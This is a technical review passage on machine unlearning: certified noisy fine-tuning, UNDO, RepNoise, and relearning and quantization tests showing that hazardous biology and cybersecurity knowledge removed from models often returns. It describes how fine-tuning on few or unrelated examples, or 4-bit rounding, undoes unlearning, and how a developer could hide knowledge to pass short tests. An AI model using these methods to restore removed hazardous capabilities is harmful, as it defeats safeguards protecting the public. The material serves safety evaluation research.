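θ_{t+1} = θ_t − γ × (clip(g_t) + λθ_t) + ξ_{t+1}

θ_t is the weights at step t, g_t is the gradient on the retained data, and γ is the learning rate. The clip function shortens the gradient if it exceeds a set length. λθ_t is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise.

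The guarantee comes from comparing two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original model and the other from a model retrained without the deleted examples. Both runs use only retained data, so neither adds information about the deleted examples. Weight decay pulls the two models together, clipping limits how far their gradients can push them apart, and the noise obscures the remaining difference. The effect of the noise accumulates over many steps, so each step needs much less noise than a single addition would. The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the loss. Earlier methods needed such assumptions, which neural networks rarely satisfy.

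Koloskova and colleagues used noisy fine-tuning to remove the influence of a random 10% of the training data from a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. After the noisy steps, they fine-tuned the network normally, and it reached 40% accuracy after 10 epochs, or passes through the data. Retraining from scratch took 18 epochs, and the method that adds all the noise at once took 12. To reach 50%, noisy fine-tuning needed 23 epochs and retraining needed 30.

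They attribute the faster recovery to useful information left over from the original model, but the settings of one run make this doubtful. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, weight decay halves every weight at each step. After 30 steps, about a billionth of each original value remains, obscured by the noise. The single-dose method should also preserve almost nothing, yet it too beat retraining. Perhaps the noise gave the network a better random starting point than the usual one.

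*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect little of what a model learned to survive. The guarantee in noisy fine-tuning holds for any starting model, including one with random weights. If the procedure could turn a trained model into an accurate unlearned model in a few steps, the guarantee implies that it would almost always do nearly as well from random weights in the same number of steps, which would make it a faster way to train a network from scratch. So a procedure with a guarantee this broad can't both reach high accuracy and take far fewer steps than retraining.

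In their experiments, noisy fine-tuning reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small image model with the transformer design common in language models, from 88% to below 20%. Another 300 steps of normal fine-tuning did not restore it. When a model has millions of weights, the noise vector added at each step can easily be much longer than the clipped gradient.

Dolgova and Stich made two changes. First, they divided the weight space into 2 to 10 orthogonal blocks and added noise to one block at a time. The value of σ stays the same, but with 10 equal blocks each addition of noise moves the weights only about a third as far, and the network can adjust between additions. Second, they replaced the worst-case starting distance with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, based on ten pairs of training runs with and without the deleted data. When they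 deleted a whole CIFAR-10 category, the unlearned network scored 83.4% on test images from the other categories, compared with 86.1% for a retrained one. Unlearning took less than a minute, and retraining took 46 minutes. The guarantee depends on the distance estimate. If the true distance is larger, the certificate has to be recalculated and becomes weaker.

Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, reduce the noise in another way. Standard calculations set the noise high enough for the most sensitive possible dataset, but unlearning only has to match retraining on the data that remain. Suppose the model is the median of a list of incomes between zero and a million. In the worst case, one extra person could move the median by an amount comparable to the whole range, but if thousands of people earn close to the median, one person barely moves it. Heinzler and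 colleagues prove that the noise can depend on this smaller shift without weakening the certificate. For one established unlearning method, if the loss on the retained data is twice as curved as in the worst case, the required noise falls by a factor of eight. They test only simple models, such as logistic regression, and leave large models to future work.

These certificates cover only networks much smaller than modern language models. The two networks that Koloskova and colleagues trained from scratch had about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. They also certified the last layers of ResNet-18, a standard image network, after training the rest on public data that did not need to be forgotten. Dolgova and Stich certified whole networks, the largest being ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights. An 8-billion-weight language model is roughly 700 times larger, and Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge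 that their method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows.

### Deleting examples and removing abilities

Even a certificate for a large language model would not show that the model had lost an ability. It only limits how much the model can differ from one trained without the deleted examples. Suppose a developer deletes 100 virology papers but keeps textbooks that cover the same facts. A model retrained without the papers would still know those facts, so the unlearned model could know them too and still meet the certificate's terms.

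Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their work, which concerns training examples, from removing topics or concepts. To use a certificate against a capability, a developer would have to find and delete every example that contributed to it. The same labelling problem makes it hard to filter data before training. The forget sets used with WMDP are only samples of text on the unwanted subject, and some of that text may never have been in the model's training data. Certifying the removal of those samples would show very little about what the model can do.

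### The right outputs with the wrong weights

Lee and colleagues asked whether a language model has lost a piece of knowledge if it behaves exactly like a model that never learned it. They trained one model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and another on the English alone. The second, data-filtered model showed how a model that had never learned Korean would behave.

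They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages. This is distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. For comparison, they trained a second student with random starting weights on the same outputs. In both cases, the difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's fell almost to zero.

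Next they fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and reported the fastest relearning at each point. The student that had started as the bilingual model soon recovered its Korean. The one that had started from random weights learned Korean at about the same speed as the teacher, which had never seen it. The results were similar for their arithmetic models, which had 300 million weights.

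The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning must come from their starting weights. The former bilingual model had learned to predict Korean text as badly as its teacher did, but much of what it knew was still in its weights. This is a problem for most unlearning by fine-tuning, because the knowledge could remain even if a developer matched a filtered model's responses perfectly.

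A filtered teacher is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with models that had undergone unlearning by gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU, and distilled each into a student with random initial weights. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the filtered model. Distillation helped less for RMU on arithmetic, probably because the teacher had kept more of the unwanted skill and less of the wanted one.

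Half of the students' training text was Korean, but they could learn little Korean from it because they were copying the teacher's predictions. The maximum-entropy teacher had a loss of 12.38 on Korean text, up from 3.47 before unlearning. Spreading its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens would have given a loss of 12.45, so its predictions contained almost no information about which Korean word came next. Its loss on English text had barely changed, so the students could still learn English from it.

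### Damaging a model and repairing it

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training the original model again. To save some of that cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer first unlearns the model with an ordinary method and keeps a copy as the teacher. The student is a damaged version of the same model, with weights

θ' = (1 − α)θ + αβN

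Here θ is a weight of the unlearned model and N is a random number of the kind used to initialise a new network. The first term shrinks the weight and the second adds noise. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set the overall damage, and β to set the size of the noise. Distillation then repairs the student by training it to match the teacher's outputs.

Take a weight of 0.08, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a random draw of N = −0.05. The new weight is

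0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.032 − 0.003 = 0.029

Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking. With α = 0 the weight would stay at 0.08, and with α = 1 and β = 1 it would become −0.05, as in a new network.

More damage made the forgetting last longer, but the repair then took more computation. Lee and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β fixed at 0.1, and continued each repair until the student had recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or gone through the pretraining data once. For Korean, even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning, and resistance rose roughly in line with the computation used. For multiplication and division, the benefit was meaningful only when α was at least 0.55. With α = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At its strongest, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance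 with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train that model. The developer had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would have required labelling all of it.

This probably does not conflict with the finding that collateral damage makes forgetting easier to reverse, because UNDO repairs the damage before release. The repair uses a teacher that does not show the unwanted knowledge, so it should not restore that knowledge. If a developer releases a damaged model, someone else can repair it with text that contains the knowledge.

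### How much the noise contributes

Lee and colleagues also varied α and β together, using four values of each. Resistance to relearning and the compute needed for repair both depended mostly on α. The size of the noise, β, mattered mainly at α = 0.1, and noise well below the size normally used to initialize a network generally worked at least as well as the full amount.

A rough calculation suggests why the noise has so little effect. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the old weights by 0.4 and the random numbers by 0.06. If the two start with about the same spread, the shrunken weights are nearly seven times as large as the noise, so the noise alone cannot have erased most of the information. Shrinking the weights cannot have erased it either, because dividing them by 1 − α reverses the shrinking. Most of the removal must happen during repair, when the network rebuilds its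 abilities from the teacher's outputs and overwrites what was there. The damage is what forces this rebuilding, since an undamaged copy would already match its teacher and distillation would leave it almost unchanged.

The update used in certified unlearning also combines shrinking, noise and training on what the model should keep. It continues until it can be proved that the original weights no longer matter, while UNDO stops much earlier and relies on relearning tests. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method between the two. It repeatedly mixes the current weights with newly drawn random ones until they resemble the weights of an untrained network. If each round scales the old weights to 90% of their size, about 12% of the original size remains after 20 rounds. The method is meant to slow relearning by giving the network a less favourable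 starting point. This is based on earlier findings that the condition number, a measure of how unevenly a network responds in different directions, is higher before training than after. Training tends to be slower when this number is high.

### Noise in the activations

RepNoise, short for representation noising, changes a model's weights through ordinary training rather than by adding noise to them. Rosati and colleagues introduced it in *Representation Noising* (2024) as a defence against people who fine-tune open-weight models for harmful purposes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists three parts of RepNoise's training objective. One makes the model worse at predicting harmful text, one preserves its performance on harmless tasks, and one pushes its activations on harmful text towards a random distribution.

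This makes RepNoise more selective than uniform weight noise, which affects every input. RepNoise trains the model to produce noise-like activations only on harmful text. Rosati and colleagues apply the noise target only to the answer, because training became less stable when they included the harmful question too. They want to remove the information about harmful text from the activations at every layer, so that someone who fine-tunes the model cannot build on it. But the weights may still contain that information even if the activations do not. Zephyr-7B still had much of its biology knowledge after RMU, which also disrupts activations.

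In Lee and colleagues' comparison on Korean and arithmetic, RepNoise resisted light relearning better than 500 steps of relearning, which restored much of the lost ability. UNDO was more resistant at both strengths. On WMDP, RepNoise withstood some kinds of fine-tuning fairly well but was much more vulnerable when the testers slightly shrank and perturbed the weights first. This small change apparently disrupted the defence more than the underlying knowledge.

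### UNDO on WMDP

For the WMDP experiments, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google with about 2 billion weights. They unlearned biology or cybersecurity with maximum entropy or RMU and then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0. Setting β to zero removes the noise, so UNDO damaged the model only by multiplying every weight by 0.75. The results are evidence for shrinking and repairing a model, but the experiments didn't test adding noise to it.

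UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity with both unlearning methods, even under the most effective fine-tuning test the researchers tried. It also lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 percentage points. With that loss taken into account, UNDO was among the best methods for biology and competitive for cybersecurity, but it did not have the clear lead it had on Korean and arithmetic.

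Greater damage would probably have made the forgetting more durable, but the model could not recover from it. Its MMLU score was 55% originally and 49% after repair at α = 0.25. At α = 0.35 it recovered only to 37%, and at α = 0.6 it stayed at 25%, which is chance level. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of repair training. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion on which Google had trained the model. If Gemma-2-2B needed the same share of its training data as the small language model did at α = 0.6, which was 35%, repair would take about 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as they used. They expect that AI companies could afford more repair training and would have the original training data for it, but they did not test this.

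## Testing removal by fine-tuning the model again

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how much of the lost ability comes back. It is hard to tell whether the model still had the knowledge or the fine-tuning has just taught it. Lee and colleagues could tell by comparing their models with one that had never been trained on Korean, but most testers have no such model.

A model's score can also rise when the fine-tuning examples contain none of the tested answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this with Phi-1.5, a small language model released before *TOFU*'s invented authors existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, and its accuracy on other questions from the same collection rose significantly. They attribute the gain to spurious correlations,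 which are patterns in the questions that help a model pick the right option without knowing the fact.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on a dataset from which they had filtered hazardous biology. When they then trained these models on deliberately inaccurate biology texts, WMDP scores often went up. They suspect that the texts tuned the models to biology in a way that helped them exploit patterns in the test questions.

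Relearning tests differ mainly in what the tester trains the model on. This can be the forgotten material itself, unrelated text, or some of the forgotten facts, with the rest kept for testing.

### Training on the forgotten material

Fine-tuning on the whole forget set shows whether someone with the right data could restore the ability. It doesn't show whether the knowledge was still in the model, because the fine-tuning could have taught it from scratch. Testers therefore use very few examples or measure how quickly the ability returns.

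In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on five examples from the WMDP biology forget set. The original model scored 64.4% on the biology questions. Fine-tuning raised the RMU version's score from 29.9% to 62.4% and the NPO version's from 29.5% to 47.4%. Five examples cannot contain the answers to most of 1,273 questions, so the RMU model cannot have learned most of what it regained from them. Proud and Fram's recovery of Perl from eight programs supports the same inference.

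The inference weakens as the number of examples grows. Deeb and Roger object that tests of relearning speed have no reliable baseline. If a model needs 300 steps to recover the knowledge, distinguishing fast relearning from ordinary learning requires knowing how long a model that never had the knowledge would take. Some defences also work by slowing down fine-tuning, which can make hidden knowledge look absent.

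### Training on unrelated text

A model can't learn the forgotten facts from text unrelated to them. Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on ten examples from WMDP's biology retain set, which covers ordinary biology and does not overlap with the forget set. The RMU model reached 61.6% and the NPO model 52.7%, while MMLU scores changed by less than 2 points. With 1,000 examples, both models recovered completely. Feng and colleagues cite 62.4% as the result of unrelated fine-tuning, but that figure comes from the forget-set experiment. The correct figure, 61.6%, is almost as high, so their argument still holds.

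Łucki and colleagues trained a third model to refuse hazardous questions instead of unlearning the knowledge behind them. After fine-tuning on the same ten examples, its score recovered to 57.0%, between those of the two unlearned models. They conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does.

Ordinary biology is still fairly close to hazardous biology. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) fine-tuned on more general text. They first applied two unlearning methods, RMU and a form of gradient ascent, to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous knowledge. They then fine-tuned the four resulting models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. This brought every model to within 2 percentage points of its original WMDP biology score, which was 66.3% for Zephyr and 71.0% for Llama. A few of the pages may have covered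 relevant biology, but hardly enough to teach the subject in a short training run.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for why training on unrelated text undoes unlearning so well, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change. If unrelated text produces activations along the same directions, as their theory assumes for the relearning data, training on it will undo much of the unlearning.

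The form of the fine-tuning text also matters, sometimes more than its subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget ten of the invented authors, then tested whether fine-tuning brought back their full names. They fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same ten authors or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The questions about different authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names, even though only the other set mentioned those names. In one comparison, they restored names after a few steps, while the questions about the same ten authors restored none even after many.

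If fine-tuning on unrelated text restores a model's performance, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed, provided the model is not just guessing better. If performance doesn't recover, the result is harder to interpret, because the text may have had the wrong form to undo the suppression.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's experiment has the advantages of both approaches. It trains the model on the same kind of material it was supposed to forget, so it has a good chance of undoing the suppression, but the training facts do not reveal the test facts.

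This method randomly divides the facts to be unlearned into a training set T and a test set V. The developer trains the model to unlearn both sets. The tester then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, training on T should weaken that tendency for V as well.

This test works only if the facts are independent. For instance, knowing that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Deeb and Roger built four datasets to meet this requirement.

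| Dataset | Facts to forget | How the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Academic questions from five broad categories | Pretraining | Five other MMLU categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Random birth years for random names | Fine-tuning before the experiment | MMLU questions |

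The original WMDP was unsuitable because many of its questions overlap, either testing the same skill with different numbers or asking about the same fact in different words. Deeb and Roger filtered the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions so strictly that only 785 remained, and most of those they discarded were probably not duplicates. Each of the four datasets had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts formed T (628 questions), and the fifth formed V.

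They used Llama 3 8B for most experiments and tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and one they call random incorrect answer, which fine-tunes the model on sentences that state the wrong multiple-choice options as facts. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the later fine-tuning and testing, because a model that has forgotten a fact should not know it in any format.

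Unlearning can always succeed by ruining the model, so the main results include only models whose retain-set accuracy fell by no more than 5% of its original value. A model that started at 60%, for example, had to stay at 57% or above. Deeb and Roger then fine-tuned each model on T with six learning rates, for six passes through the data, and kept the best result on V. They did this for two choices of V and averaged the scores. They estimated that sampling error could move a score by up to 5.5 points in either direction.

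Gradient difference and RMU greatly lowered accuracy on the facts from pretraining, and the random incorrect answer method lowered it less. Fine-tuning on T then brought accuracy on V back to near its original level for all three methods, with a recovery rate of at least 88%.

The 5% limit does not explain why the methods failed to remove more. When Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough to lower retain-set accuracy to 25% in the Years experiment, fine-tuning still recovered most of the forgotten dates. Gradient ascent with no retain loss often failed too, even though nothing in its training objective protected the rest of the model.

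Xiao and colleagues found similar results for RMU in 2026, when they applied the same test to Llama-3.1-8B with filtered sets of WMDP questions. RMU cut the cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 28.7%, and fine-tuning on T raised it to 54.6%. In biology, the score fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and recovered to 49.8%. RMU also lowered the MMLU score from 65.1% to 52.8% in the cybersecurity experiment and to 45.5% in the biology experiment, so it again caused heavy collateral damage without removing most of the knowledge.

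### What the recovery rate measures

Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as

recovery rate = A_unlearned / A_original

where A_unlearned is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T, and A_original is the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. Both models get the extra training because it may also improve their handling of multiple-choice questions. If only the unlearned model had this practice, the rate would count better test-taking as recovered knowledge.

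The rate does not subtract the 25% that a model would get by guessing. Suppose the unlearned model scores 53% after fine-tuning and the original scores 60%. The recovery rate is 53/60, or 88%. Subtracting the guessing score from both gives

(53 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 28/35 = 80%

A model that guessed at random would have a rate of 42% under the first formula and zero under the second. The correction therefore makes unlearning look slightly more effective, though most of the knowledge still comes back. It also increases the uncertainty. An error of up to 5.5 points in either direction in the 53% score alone could put the corrected rate anywhere from 64% to 96%.

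Other papers use the word "recovery" for different quantities. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts the score before retraining from the score after it.

If the unlearned model in the example had scored 30% before fine-tuning, its recovery by this measure would be 23 points. Unlearning had lowered its score by 30 points, so the recovery could also be reported as 77% of the loss. All of these figures describe the same result, so recovery numbers from different papers can be compared only after they are converted to the same formula.

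### Why facts from fine-tuning behave differently

The results differed on Random Birthdays, where RMU still had a high recovery rate but gradient difference and random incorrect answer had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly every birthday, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so fine-tuning recovered very little after those two methods.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. A well-known fact probably also appears in many more contexts during pretraining than during a short round of fine-tuning, so pretraining may store it in more places.

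Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They fine-tuned only the first half of the model's layers on random birthdays until the model got 98% right. They then ran gradient difference on the second half alone, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the birthdays the model was meant to forget fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. Fine-tuning on T quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%. Facts learned by fine-tuning are therefore recoverable when unlearning cannot change the layers that store them. The experiment also confirms that the test can detect hidden knowledge when it is known to be there.

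A few duplicate names in an early version of Random Birthdays hid the difference between the two kinds of facts. The duplicates had different birth years, and fine-tuning on T recovered the forgotten information. After a peer reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the gradient difference and random incorrect answer methods.

If Random Birthdays is typical, experiments with invented facts, such as those in *TOFU*, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. But Deeb and Roger tested only one such dataset.

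### Better scores without recovered knowledge

A 2026 comparison of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows how hard it can be to interpret a higher score after fine-tuning. Each version was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems that contains no hazardous biology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. The table gives percentages before and after this fine-tuning. ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains a model to say that it does not know.

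| Unlearning method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

Five of the six models gained at least 17 points on WMDP, and the sixth, IDK-AP, gained 5. The RMU result is the clearest because the model regained most of its biology score while its MMLU score fell slightly.

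The gradient difference model, however, started at chance level on MMLU, so unlearning had ruined its ability to answer questions on any subject. Mathematics training repaired much of this general damage, and the biology score rose too. Any biology knowledge the model regained must still have been in its weights, because the mathematics problems could not have taught it. But a repaired model can also guess better because it can understand the answer options again, and the WMDP score does not distinguish recovered knowledge from better guessing. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a similar case, in which relearning raised a collapsed Zephyr model's general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%.

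The models' written answers are another reason for caution. Both NPO models scored higher but wrote incoherent text. The two RMU models began to answer some questions correctly after a different intervention, which blocked a direction in their activations. In a small sample of these answers, the reasoning supported the chosen option only 40% to 47% of the time. In the rest, it contradicted the option, made no sense or gave no real support. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

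These percentages probably understate how much knowledge returned. Even on questions that the two models had answered correctly both before and after the intervention, only 60% to 63% of the answers had sound reasoning. Some of the bad explanations therefore come from lasting damage to the models' writing, which is a poor guide to whether they know the answer.

The apparent recovery also depends on the scoring method. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and tested them on WMDP biology. With the usual scoring by answer letter, the models tended to return to the original score. The researchers did not see the same recovery when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, especially in NPO models. A tester who reports only letter scores may be measuring a skill that does not carry over to ordinary use.

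### Controls for a relearning test

The best control is a model trained on filtered data and then given the same fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models with 6.9 billion weights, along with an unfiltered one. They also made versions of the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which disrupts activations on harmful text much as RMU does. When they fine-tuned all the models on the same Wikitext text, the circuit-breaking versions rapidly regained their biology scores but the filtered models did not improve, so the text could not have taught the biology.

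Training a filtered model of this size takes a lot of compute, since each one required 550 billion tokens. Using facts that an existing model cannot know takes less. Deeb and Roger took a Llama model that had never seen the random birthdays and fine-tuned it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, slightly above chance. Choosing the best of many settings on a test this small can easily add a few points, and a control shows roughly how many.

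Testers also need to measure general ability before and after the fine-tuning, as the gradient-difference model shows. If MMLU rises along with WMDP, some of the WMDP gain may come from general repair rather than recovered knowledge. This is less likely if MMLU stays level.

The tester should try several learning rates, because a setting that works on one model may fail on another. Deeb and Roger tried an unusually wide range of settings on a model protected by RepNoise. Some recovered little, but the best worked as well as fine-tuning the original model. Runs should also be repeated, because results vary randomly. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that the random seed, the dataset and the number of passes through it all affected safety scores, often substantially. The tester should search just as widely on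 the control model, or the unlearned model will have more chances to score high by luck.

Finally, the test needs a stated amount of data and number of training steps. Yoon and colleagues found that unequal numbers of steps had probably distorted results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, in which text on the forgotten topic restored more knowledge than unrelated text. BLUR used one training pass over each dataset, so larger datasets got more steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave each dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the apparent advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In one benchmark about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as descriptions of the books' characters.

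Feng and colleagues want the budget to include how much information the test could put into the model. Their example is a 100-token prompt that a computer search had optimised to recover WMDP answers. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle contain those answers.

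This calculation gives an upper limit on how much information the prompt contains. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prompt on only six questions, which could not have supplied the answers to hundreds of others. But they also used the original model to guide the search, and that model could answer many of those questions correctly. A full budget should therefore list any models used in the test as well as the training examples.

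### Why a failed recovery does not prove removal

Deeb and Roger express the developer's goal as choosing the unlearning method U that minimises

max over attacks of: expected accuracy on V after the attack

An attack here is any procedure, such as fine-tuning on T, that uses the unlearned weights and the facts in T to recover V. A high score from a single attack shows that information remained. A low score shows only that this attack did not recover it, since another attack could score much higher.

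Weak tests can miss knowledge that stronger ones find. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports on a version of Yi-6B unlearned by gradient ascent. Jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and rounding the weights all left the model's score on the forgotten task near zero, but a relearning test raised the score to 78.2%, compared with 78.9% before unlearning.

Fine-tuning can fail in the same way if the budget is too small. In Xiao and colleagues' simplified theory, the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses along one direction in the activations is approximately

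1 − exp(−c × v × n)

where v is how much the activations vary along that direction, n is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Suppose 100 steps reverse 90% of the change along a direction with high variation. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the same 100 steps would reverse only about 2%, and it would take 10,000 steps to reach 90%. A developer could therefore pass a short test by hiding knowledge along directions that fine-tuning is slow to change.

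Xiao and colleagues designed an unlearning method to target those directions. With its most resistant version, the cybersecurity score was 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after fine-tuning on T, far below RMU's 54.6%, while MMLU stayed within half a point of the original. But their theory could explain this result even if the knowledge is still there and just slow to return. They also argue that further training would not reliably restore these directions, because its effects on them average out. Even if that is right, the information might still be extracted by means other than fine-tuning.

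A model can also fail to recover forgotten knowledge because it has lost its general abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with this damage regained almost nothing on the forgotten questions, because the fine-tuning did not restore their general abilities. Their weights might still have held the knowledge, but the test cannot detect it in a model that cannot answer any kind of question.

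## How rounding the weights changes what a model seems to have forgotten

Relearning tests change a model's weights on purpose, but rounding also changes the weights of almost every model between training and use. Computers store each weight with a limited number of bits, called its precision. Developers often train models with 32 bits per weight (the fp32 format) and usually release them with 16, often in the bf16 format. Many users then reduce the weights to 8 or 4 bits, a step called quantization, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes in fp32, 16 in bf16 and about 4 at 4 bits.

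Quantization rounds each weight to a nearby value that the smaller number format can represent. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classify it as an unintentional perturbation of the weights, in contrast to deliberate relearning. Unlike adding random noise, simple rounding always gives the same result for the same weight. If unlearning changed a weight only slightly, the old and new values can round to the same number, which erases the change.

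Rounding cannot teach a model anything, because the rounded weights Q(U(θ)) depend only on the unlearned weights U(θ). In the notation used earlier to define removal,

I(Q(U(θ)); Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y)

If a model recites a forgotten passage after rounding, the information must already have been in its weights, which fine-tuning rarely shows as clearly. But rounding can change how well a model guesses, so *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) counts a higher score as recovery only if scores on matched control questions do not rise by a similar amount.

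### When a change is too small to store

A bf16 number has 8 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. For a weight w between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the gap is 2^(e−7), and a change Δ disappears if it is smaller than half of that:

|Δ| < 2^(e−8)

A weight of 0.0123 lies between 2^−7 (about 0.0078) and 2^−6 (about 0.0156), where neighboring bf16 numbers are 2^−14, or about 0.000061, apart. The nearest bf16 number is about 0.01233. Adding 0.00001 gives 0.01234, which rounds back to 0.01233, so the change is lost. Adding 0.0001 gives 0.01243, which rounds to 0.01245, so the change remains and is slightly larger. In general, rounding erases a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight.

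Rounding after every training step can erase changes that would survive a single rounding at the end. Suppose 100 steps each add 0.00001 to the same weight. If training keeps the weight in fp32, the total change is 0.001, which survives a later conversion to bf16. If training stores the weight in bf16, each change is rounded away before the next is added, so the weight stays the same. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) calculates that a step of 0.00001 cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004. In one component of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, 88% of the weights are larger than that.

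At 4 bits the gaps are much wider. A simple scheme with N bits divides the weights into groups and sets the gap for each group to

gap = largest absolute weight in the group / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.08, the gap between adjacent rounded values is 0.000625 at 8 bits and 0.01 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, every weight between 0.005 and 0.015 becomes 0.01. A weight of 0.0123 would have to change by at least 0.0027 to round to a different value.

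### Forgotten text that returned at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested how rounding affects unlearning on MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They used gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with two kinds of retain loss. Before rounding, the models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After rounding to 4 bits, they had 83%.

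The table shows results for the news articles. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | – | 18.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 |

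Rounding to 8 bits hardly affected the unlearned models. At 4 bits, the NPO model reproduced the articles it was meant to forget almost as well as the original model did at 4 bits. Its score on questions about the retained articles also rose from 38.6 to 48.2, the same as the original's at 4 bits. Rounding reversed both the forgetting and the side effects of unlearning, as one would expect if it had largely restored the original weights. The model unlearned by gradient ascent without a retain loss did not recover, but only because the unlearning had already ruined it.

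The size of the recovery depends on which of the original model's scores is the baseline. For one method on the novels, Zhang and colleagues report that retention rose from 13% to about 89%. The 89% matches the unlearned model's 4-bit score (75.6) divided by the original's 4-bit score (85.3). Dividing by the original's full-precision score (99.8) gives 76%, which is still a large recovery.

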